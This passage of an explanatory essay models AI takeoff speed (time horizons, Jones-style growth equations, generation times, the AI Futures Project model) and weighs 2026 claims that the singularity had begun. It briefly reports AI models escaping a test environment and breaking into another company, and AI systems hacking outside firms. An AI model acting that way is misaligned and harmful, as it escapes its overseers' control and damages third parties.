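The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. At a doubling time of four months, the two ends are almost 15 months apart on the trend.

Cotra also doubts that human hours remain a good unit for very long tasks. Several people can split a month-long project by working on different parts, but they can't usefully split an hour-long bug fix. A task that would take one engineer a year may consist of many tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that reliably completes 80 hours of work might be able to sustain projects of any length, with some copies managing others, and its measured time horizon would rise sharply. Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. The two measures are nearly equal for short tasks, but for long ones a single engineer's time can be many times the team's, so a forecaster has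 to choose whether to compare AI with a person or an organization.

Cotra expects some loss when people or AIs divide up a project, because everyone benefits from understanding the whole. Still, she guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it, and gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved in the same direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

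### If people get faster too

METR's hours are based on how fast people worked when it timed them. A forecaster who prefers a moving baseline can adjust for better tools. Suppose the bar is a task that takes a skilled person one working month, about 167 hours. If tools make people *k* times as fast, they can do in one month what would have taken METR's testers *k* months. The bar rises from 167 hours to 167 × *k*, and the machine needs log₂(*k*) further doublings to reach it.

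| How many times as fast people are with tools (*k*) | Extra doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

The time horizon of AI models doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the four-month trend reaches one working month in about May 2027. If tools make people twice as fast, the date becomes September 2027, and if they make people ten times as fast, it becomes June 2028. Even without any tools, using the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon instead of 12 hours gives dates from July 2026 to October 2027. So the uncertainty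 about that one model's horizon changes the date more than doubling people's speed does.

The gains measured so far are smaller than a doubling. In METR's follow-up trial, the returning developers saved an estimated 18 percent of their time, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.2, or a delay of one month. The 18 percent estimate is uncertain and probably too low.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant until AI reaches the bar and that METR's tasks represent the work in question. It also assumes that tools speed people up equally on tasks of every length. If they help with an hour of coding but not with planning a month-long project, no single value of *k* is right for both. More importantly, a tool might let people do things they could never have done without it, however long they had, and a ratio of speeds can't represent that. Like the earlier example with invented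 numbers, the calculation also ignores any effect that faster engineers have on the pace of AI.

The least realistic assumption is that *k* stays constant. If it instead starts at 1 and doubles every year while horizons double every four months, machines gain three doublings a year and people gain one, so machines catch up at two-thirds of the previous speed. Machines then take 23 months instead of 15 to get from 12 hours to a working month.

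If the doubling time is four months, no fixed gain in workers' speed from using AI could explain the 56 years between AI Impacts' two forecast dates, because that period would contain 168 doublings. Survey respondents who gave the later date may have pictured workers whose tools keep improving along with the machines, but they could equally have expected AI progress to slow or some occupations to need abilities that METR's software tasks don't test.

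## How do assumptions about human researchers change the forecast speed of takeoff?

Takeoff begins roughly when AI reaches human level. To predict its speed, forecasters need to know how quickly AI improves once machines do all the research, but people have done almost all AI research so far. Their models therefore use figures from human research for how much a field gains from hiring, how quickly its good ideas run out, and how far the best researchers outperform ordinary ones.

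If human researchers were more capable, full automation would arrive sooner, but progress afterwards would hardly change unless part of the work still depended on people. Assumptions about how much researchers differ from each other can matter more. In one prominent model, they help determine whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation.

### A growth model with people in it

Many recent models of takeoff start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe economic growth. Toby Ord sets it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. Technology then improves at the rate

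d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

The number δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then once technology has doubled, the same team improves it at only about three-quarters of the earlier percentage rate. Thorstad gives the example of farming in developed countries, where spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent after inflation from 1971 to 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

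If the number of researchers stays constant, technology in this model keeps improving but can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to exponential population growth.

Automation changes the equation because machines can be the researchers:

1. Let *A* now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available for research.
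2. The amount of research labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.
3. Putting this into Jones's equation gives d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays constant, growth is exponential when the exponent of *A* is 1, slower when it is below 1, and faster when it is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and growth is faster than exponential if the extra workers more than make up for the harder problems. For illustration, the table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

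| β | Exponent of *A* | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times | 10 years |

In the top row, efficiency would double infinitely many times in just under four years. In the bottom row, efficiency never becomes infinite, but a thousandfold gain in ten years would still be very fast. Crossing the threshold matters much more in the long run than over the first few doublings.

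Papers define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, but the same λ and β can give *r* = 1.2 in one notation and 1.5 in the other.

Ord points out that the standard model of takeoff speed describes what he calls a labour explosion rather than a true intelligence explosion. The machines become more numerous and cheaper to run, but the model holds the quality of every researcher, human or machine, at about today's human level, so it doesn't include Good's ultraintelligent machine. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

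### What the human record says about λ and β

Forecasters can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. Suppose that software efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady percentage rates. In Jones's equation, that can happen only if the gain from extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work, and it follows that

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour.

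Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research labour. They estimate that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for training a model and about four months for running one. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the four-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort needed to sustain it, so full automation could set off accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Dramatically more capable systems might then follow within months.

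The forecast depends on how fast the research workforce grew. If efficiency doubles twice a year and the number of researchers doubles once a year, the ratio of the two rates is 2. If the number of researchers doubles three times a year, the ratio is two-thirds, and progress slows down after automation instead of accelerating.

Headcount is also an accurate measure of research labour only if the average researcher's productivity stays constant. Suppose the number of researchers doubles each year while better tools raise each one's output by 40 percent a year. Research labour then grows 2.8-fold a year, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.35. If the field instead grew by hiring less able people, labour grew more slowly than headcount and the true ratio is higher. An estimate that treats human researchers as unchanging can therefore be too high or too low. It can also attribute to researchers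 progress that came from having more chips for experiments.

Even a perfect estimate would describe research by people, and λ is the exponent less likely to carry over to machines. Ten thousand copies of one AI system might all try the same idea, which would make duplication worse than in a human field. They might also share every result immediately and divide up the work better than any laboratory does. According to a reader who summarized the equations, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) applies a discount for duplicated coding work with an exponent of about 0.5. The reader suggested that superhuman researchers might coordinate better, and one of the modellers agreed that people and machines should ideally have different penalties for duplication.

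The difficulty of the remaining problems, which β represents, depends on the kind of technology and, less obviously, on who does the research. To check how progress might go if a new approach replaced language models, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms in general. On problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families of algorithms had barely become more efficient over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. A new approach to AI might fall into any of these groups.

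Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* adds inputs for how much the first automated researchers speed up progress and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that half the inputs for one central estimate came from asking five employees of AI laboratories to guess. The reader also saw no justification for the figure for diminishing returns to parallel labour (λ here). These objections are a good reason not to rely on the estimates' exact values, though they don't show that the estimates are wrong.

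### Better researchers before and after automation

If a mixture of training, medicine and software doubled every AI researcher's output tomorrow, research would go about 1.5 times as fast with λ at 0.6. Progress that a team of constant size would have made in ten years would take 6.6 years. Speeding up research by the same factor again would require another doubling of human output.

This estimate treats a researcher who produces twice as much like two researchers, which may be too pessimistic. Two people can waste time on the same idea, but one person who chooses better ideas doesn't duplicate anyone's work. If none of the extra output were duplicated, progress would be twice as fast. The speedup in the example is therefore between 1.5 and 2 times.

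Real gains so far are smaller. With the same λ, the roughly 1.2-fold gain in METR's follow-up trial would speed up research by 12 percent if research consisted entirely of coding.

More able people would also build better machines sooner, and Kendiukhov's model shows how large that effect could be. He notes that most similar models assume zero growth in human intelligence, and his own also holds human intelligence constant. In his example, people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines. Machine intelligence grows at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of the engineers, and at first it doubles every year and a half. Machines overtake people after ten years and reach infinite intelligence about two years later.

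If people are twice as intelligent from the beginning and nothing else changes, machines have to reach 200 instead of 100, but they improve twice as fast on the way. They catch up after 5.7 years instead of ten, and the infinite point comes about 13 months after that. In this model, raising human intelligence makes machines catch up sooner, even though it also raises the level they have to reach. The result depends on the assumption that doubling intelligence doubles the rate of progress. If progress were only 1.5 times as fast, machines would catch up after about 7.6 years, which is still earlier than with unimproved people.

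Once machines do the research, raising the output of human researchers matters much less. Eth and Davidson expect developers to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. In a project with 1,000 people and enough machines to do the work of a million more, doubling the people's output would add 0.1 percent to the total labour and, with λ at 0.6, about 0.06 percent to the speed of progress.

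Researchers could also become steadily more productive as their tools improve. Suppose the effective labour of a fixed group of researchers is proportional to *A*^*b*, where *A* is software efficiency. The exponent in the growth equation is then 1 + *b*λ − β, and full automation corresponds to *b* = 1. If λ is 0.6 and *b* is one half, as in the earlier example where human ability grew as the square root of machine ability, growth is faster than exponential whenever β is below 0.3. In this model, people with improving tools could therefore drive an intelligence explosion without being replaced by machines, though it would be harder to start than under full automation, where β only has to be below 0.6.

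### Work that stays at human speed

Between the first useful AI assistants and full automation, machines do part of the work and people do the rest. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that people still have to spend at their old speed, and let machines do everything else *s* times as fast. If the steps have to happen one after another, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

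| Share that stays at human speed | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 100 times as fast | Everything else instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, research can become at most ten times faster, which interrupts the feedback loop. Once the machines are fast enough, improving them further hardly speeds up research, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Research could still make a decade of progress at the human pace in a year, but it wouldn't keep accelerating.

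Suppose that in the middle row, where machines are 100 times as fast, the remaining people learn to do their tenth of the work in half the time. The total speed-up rises from 9.2 to about 17. Doubling human speed therefore nearly doubles the total speed-up when machines do almost all the work, but has almost no effect once they do all of it. How quickly people can read, judge and decide should matter much more to a forecaster who expects them to stay involved in the work than to one who doesn't.

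Code review could plausibly be the slow part, because a person who approves a change has to understand it. The growth of review time in the Faros data fits this. But a company in a hurry could reduce the human share by having people check only a sample, or by letting another AI system do the reviewing, and accept the errors that get through. The limit of ten then depends on how much risk the company is willing to take. A government could also require human approval to slow the process down, and Ord lists meaningful human control and speed limits among the possible restrictions.

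Coding is only one part of AI research, and experts are very unsure how much the other parts would limit its speed. In the AI Futures Project's model, an unlimited supply of coding labour would make research between 2 and 201 times as fast, with 90 percent confidence. In terms of the formula, the share of the work that unlimited coding labour wouldn't speed up could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent. Much of that share is waiting for chips to run experiments, and more able researchers would help there only by choosing more informative experiments.

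### Why infinity needs ever-shorter generations

When λ exceeds β, the growth equation has a mathematical singularity, a date at which *A* becomes infinite. Such dates have a poor record as predictions. Thorstad mentions a model of world population, published by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, in which continued growth of this kind led to an infinite population by 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and then its growth rate fell. Such a model can still fit the data well for a time, and hardly anyone who uses one expects the quantity to become infinite.

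Ord finds a problem that arises well before any such limit. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in software immediately contributed to the next. Real AI improves in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy each new system. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Fermi's reactor shows how much the generation time can matter. Its neutrons took two minutes to double because, as Yudkowsky explains, about 0.6 percent of them emerged after a delay, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If the undelayed neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006-fold growth per generation, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

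If every generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* stays finite, however large the steps become. Ord proves that a singularity requires an infinite series of generations that together take a finite time and add an infinite amount to *A*.

A small difference in how fast the generations shorten can matter more to whether there is a singularity than a huge difference in how much each one gains. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if *A* is multiplied by 2^*A* each time. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, so there is a singularity even if the *n*th gain is only 1/*n*.

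Solomonoff's speed explosion satisfies both conditions, since computers double in speed each generation and the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total. The table shows the same model with a minimum generation time of one month or six months.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times the original speed | 4 times | 4 times |
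| 4 years | Infinite | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | Undefined | About 262,000 times | 64 times |

With either minimum, ordinary exponential growth replaces the singularity. In practice, the length of the minimum matters far more than the absence of a true infinity, because with a minimum of one month, growth is still so fast that somebody living through it might not care about the difference.

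Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions, but those improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training, so training runs might get shorter and progress could keep accelerating for a while. Ord accepts this but expects generation times to reach a floor.

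He considers a takeoff in several phases plausible. In this account, progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI, working at machine speed, shortens the research loop, then settles into a much steeper exponential when no human delay is left to remove. It levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

Human testing could also set a minimum time for each generation. If a developer requires human testers to spend a month on each new system before that system may build the next, each generation will take at least a month, even if training takes an hour. Testers who worked twice as fast without missing anything would halve that minimum.

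No finite stretch of growth data can establish or rule out a singularity, because the condition for one concerns the whole future course of the process. If *A* grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it would never become infinite, though the early growth would look like the start of a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that growth without a singularity isn't necessarily safe, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

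### Superintelligence measured by differences between people

The AI Futures Project's forecasts use assumptions about human researchers more directly. Its earlier takeoff model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by a forecast speed-up. If people would need ten years for a step and automation made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. An error in the estimate for human researchers therefore causes a proportional error in the forecast.

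*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the replacement model, from December 2025. The model begins with an Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI project's programming. The next stage is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the top human researcher in what the modellers call research taste: choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model then continues to superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

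These definitions use a fixed human baseline. Each is based on what a system could do if someone placed it in the present day, and the Automated Coder has to match human coders who have no AI. For superintelligence, the modellers define the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, if all those people had trained for the profession. Otherwise, the bar would depend on how many people a profession attracts and how good they are.

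The AI Futures Project sets a much lower bar for the end of takeoff than Chalmers's superintelligence, which is as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. A takeoff could be complete by the project's definition and still have most of the way to go by his.

The forecast speed also depends on how much human researchers differ from one another. According to the reader's summary of the equations, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of the median one. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The modellers estimate how many standard deviations AI gains each time effective computation doubles. They base this on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures.

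The two figures combine into one number, *m*, which is how many times research taste doubles when effective computation doubles once. It replaces λ in the familiar comparison with β. If *m* is larger than β, improvements in taste are enough to make progress accelerate without extra chips or coding. In the median case, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling of the speed of research takes about 20 percent longer than the one before.

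A wider gap between the best and the median researcher would change this. The following table keeps AI's progress in standard deviations the same and varies only how much better the 99.9th-percentile researcher is than the median. It ignores the limits the model places on taste at very high levels.

| Top researcher's taste, compared with the median | *m* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
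|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.13 | 2.6 times |
| 3.7 times (the model's figure) | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 5.3 times | 0.32 | About the same |
| 10 times | 0.44 | 0.8 times |

If the best researchers are a little over five times as good as the median, instead of 3.7 times, taste alone can keep progress from slowing down, and if the gap is larger, progress accelerates. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right for their own laboratory. The modellers mention a survey with 12 respondents as evidence of how taste varies among humans.

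A wide human range therefore makes takeoff faster if "wide" means that the best people achieve much more than ordinary ones, because a machine that climbs one standard deviation then gains more. It makes takeoff slower if "wide" means that machines need a long time to pass from ordinary to outstanding performance, as they did in chess. If AI moved through the range of research taste at half the assumed speed, *m* would fall to 0.124, and each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last.

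The model also has to extend the human pattern far beyond any human. One milestone, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, has to be twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median. That puts it more than nine standard deviations above the median, where the pattern implies about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The reader who summarized the equations had no idea whether someone at that level could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the modellers replied that the model does limit taste at very high levels, and that the exponential pattern is a good approximation around the human range. The reader also doubted the way the model averages taste across a company's researchers, because a few outstanding people who set the direction for everyone may contribute more than their share of the average.

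In 38 percent of the simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. In 17 percent, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Takeoff can be quick even without this effect, because the supply of chips also grows in the new model. The simulations gave a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43 percent chance in less than three years.

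Lifland raised these chances to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for timelines. He thinks disputes over how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about individual parameters.

Takeoff speed also depends on when the Automated Coder arrives. In the model, an earlier arrival tends to go with a faster takeoff, partly because the supply of chips is still growing quickly. Kokotajlo doubts this, arguing that if the breakthrough came late, developers would have accumulated vast computing power by then and takeoff might be extremely fast. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. In an update about three months after the model came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated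 Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

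## Had the singularity begun by the end of 2026?

In 2026, most forecasters still expected the singularity to come later, but several technology executives announced that it had already begun. The executives were right only if "singularity" means faster change, and even then the change was faster mainly in AI itself. At the end of the year, no machine surpassed the best people at everything, and people still directed AI research, although Anthropic said its model was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research.

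### The announcements

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most cautious. In May he said humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which suggests he thought the event itself was still to come.

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*), and he repeated the claim on X on 22 July. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that his evidence included AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open mathematical problems.

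Three days later, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Altman had been more careful in a 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code entirely by itself.

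In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but cited figures to support the date. The number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled since January, and new sign-ups had risen by 50 percent in a year. Kahn adds that an analysis of census data found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI may well have made it easier to start a business alone. But these figures don't measure machine intelligence, and data from one company's customers is weak evidence that a turning point in history happened on a particular day.

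### Clark's lecture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case that the singularity had begun in an October lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. The published text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark says there is now convincing evidence that it began in 2026.

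Clark dates the beginning of the singularity to 2026, but most of the acceleration that defines it is still a forecast. Although he quotes Vinge on what happens "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", his own evidence is more modest. He describes "first signs" that AI systems may be capable of science at the frontier, and he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

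Clark also expects people to remain in charge. He says every human scientist will become "more important and more powerful" by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts. He imagines the world's ten million or so scientists directing a billion virtual ones, or even ten billion. With ten billion, each scientist would supervise a thousand, and dividing an eight-hour day equally among them would leave under 30 seconds for each, too little time to check a physics calculation. The scientists' importance would have to come from choosing the questions, or from deciding which few answers to check.

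Clark partly accepts this. He says the world already has too few scientists to oversee the work, and asks how much of what AI discovers people need to understand. He answers that each field will have to make its own choices.

### Replies and interests

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the threshold hadn't been met and that he doubted Altman believed it had. Altman had recently said that AI could do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell's reply works if Altman meant Good's intelligence explosion, but he may have meant something looser. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, objected to the looser meaning: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

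The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing unusual. If he is right, neither Altman's excitement nor a sceptic's calm is evidence of whether the singularity has begun. Bostrom did, however, give a reason to think that recursive self-improvement was only showing its "first stirrings". Today's systems don't keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who starts the job afresh every day.

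The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. Clark's later lecture offers a criterion, so the complaint applies less to him. Marcus also argued that people can still switch the systems off. That matters for safety, but a machine with an off switch could still far surpass people at every intellectual activity.

All the executives who said the singularity had begun had a financial interest in the claim. Altman and Musk run AI companies. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* cites media reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps two trillion dollars. According to The Free Press Journal, Stripe's letter came with news that the company was buying an AI business, and the letter noted that 88 percent of the firms on a Forbes list of leading AI companies used Stripe's products.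 Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accused Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

Interest alone doesn't predict what an executive will say, though. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Clark acknowledges that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it, and he used the lecture to ask for restraint and strict rules.

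### Better than the best people at everything

Good's 1965 definition requires a machine to far surpass any person at all intellectual activities, so no machine meets it while people are still better at even one kind of thinking. Clark's newsletter reports an example from Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of 522 questions about what pictures and videos imply, such as whether another book would fit in a bookcase. People scored 93.1 percent, while the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent.

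People also kept a lead in work closer to AI research. In the FrontierML test, an AI agent gets a small budget for data and computing and has to produce the best model it can for each of 21 tasks. A human researcher improved the average score by 56 points with $10 per task and by 66.1 with $200. The best AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, improved it by 45.4 and 58.8 points, so it needed $200 per task to beat the person's $10 result.

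In theoretical physics, AI was far ahead of any unaided individual. Physicists around the world wrote 50 unpublished problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists involved, said he knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of them without AI. Astra at first scored in the high eighties, in percent. It disputed some of the experts' answers, and when the experts rechecked their calculations, they found subtle errors. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the experts had less reason to recheck answers that matched the models'.

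Chalmers's AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but it doesn't explicitly have to be better at everything, so it is harder to judge whether a system qualifies than it is with Good's machine. Astra might already rank above everyone if intelligence were measured mainly by physics and mathematics exams, but it would not if understanding a photograph counted equally.

### Machines improving machines

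Recursive self-improvement is easier to check, but researchers disagree about what counts. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers list Musk among those who use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, and Clark and his co-author Favaro among those who reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. Such feedback has been under way for years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of fully autonomous improvement, "We are not there yet".

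Anthropic has published the best data on how far along the singularity is. In March 2026 its model Claude carried out about 1 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision. By August the share was 26 percent. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so there is reason for some caution about the figures, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

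Extrapolating the rise from 1 to 26 percent would be a mistake. That rise took nearly five doublings, and fewer than two more would bring the share to 100 percent. At the same pace, Claude would have been leading all of Anthropic's research by about October, but that month Clark told the IMF only that AI was "contributing to its own development". The first quarter of the work is also probably the easiest to hand over.

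If the 26 percent of the work that AI leads took no time at all and everything else went at the old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. People use AI for the rest of the work too, so the real gain could be larger. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's early years, yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. If ten times the code meant that coding was ten times as fast, and research as a whole was less than twice as fast, then more than 44 percent of the work still went at the old speed.

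One experiment suggests that choosing goals is the slower part. Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety, as Shivam describes, and the agents closed 97 percent of the available gap in performance. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in the model's judgement about which goals to pursue.

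### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is improving AI strongly enough to sustain an acceleration. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean one that would continue even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The feedback has three links:

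1. A 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Each additional point on the index raises research productivity by a fraction *u*.
3. Each additional 1 percent of research effort eventually makes software λ/β percent more efficient. This is the ratio that determined whether progress accelerated in the models of takeoff.

The strength of the whole loop is 6.5 × *u* × λ/β, and the acceleration sustains itself if this is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for *u* at 15 percent, which is what the formula gives if λ/β is about 1. They estimate that *u* has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The loop then has a strength of about 0.6, so a 10 percent improvement leads to a further 6 percent, then less than 4, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent. AI is speeding up its own development, but the effect dies away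 unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

The estimate of 9 percent relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's own report was about fourfold. Such reports may be too high, since programmers in METR's randomised trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The METR note calls their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

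A more optimistic figure for λ/β would change the answer. In late September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in a personal capacity. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. The table puts those values into Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

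| λ/β | Value of *u* needed | Strength of the loop if *u* is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 0.70 |
| 1.7 | 9% | About 1 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.1 |

At the top of the range, the feedback would already be strong enough. The combination is rough because the two papers may count research effort differently, but it shows that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a system can cross such a threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it. So neither rapid progress nor the absence of a visible explosion in 2026 shows whether the threshold had been passed.

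Hinton and his co-authors don't claim that an explosion has started. They calculate that if AI research became fully automated and the returns held up, progress could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists the obstacles they recognise: limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns.

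They also define the explosion less strictly than Cunningham and colleagues do. Hinton and his co-authors mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to become infinite in a finite time, so a tenfold speed-up would be an explosion only by the looser definition.

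Clark put his name to a paper urging governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, and less than three weeks later he announced that the singularity had begun. The two statements are consistent only because he uses "singularity" for something that can start without an intelligence explosion. In May, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had estimated at least a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Good and Chalmers would use the word only after something like that had happened.

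### Faster change and an unpredictable future

The looser definitions, which require only ever-faster change, fit 2026 much better. The doubling time of AI systems' time horizons had fallen from about seven months to about four. Anthropic's leading models also came out closer together. According to figures Shivam cites, 444 days separated Claude 3 Opus from Claude Opus 4, but the next two gaps were 186 and 73 days. Release dates are weaker evidence than time horizons, because a company decides what counts as a new model.

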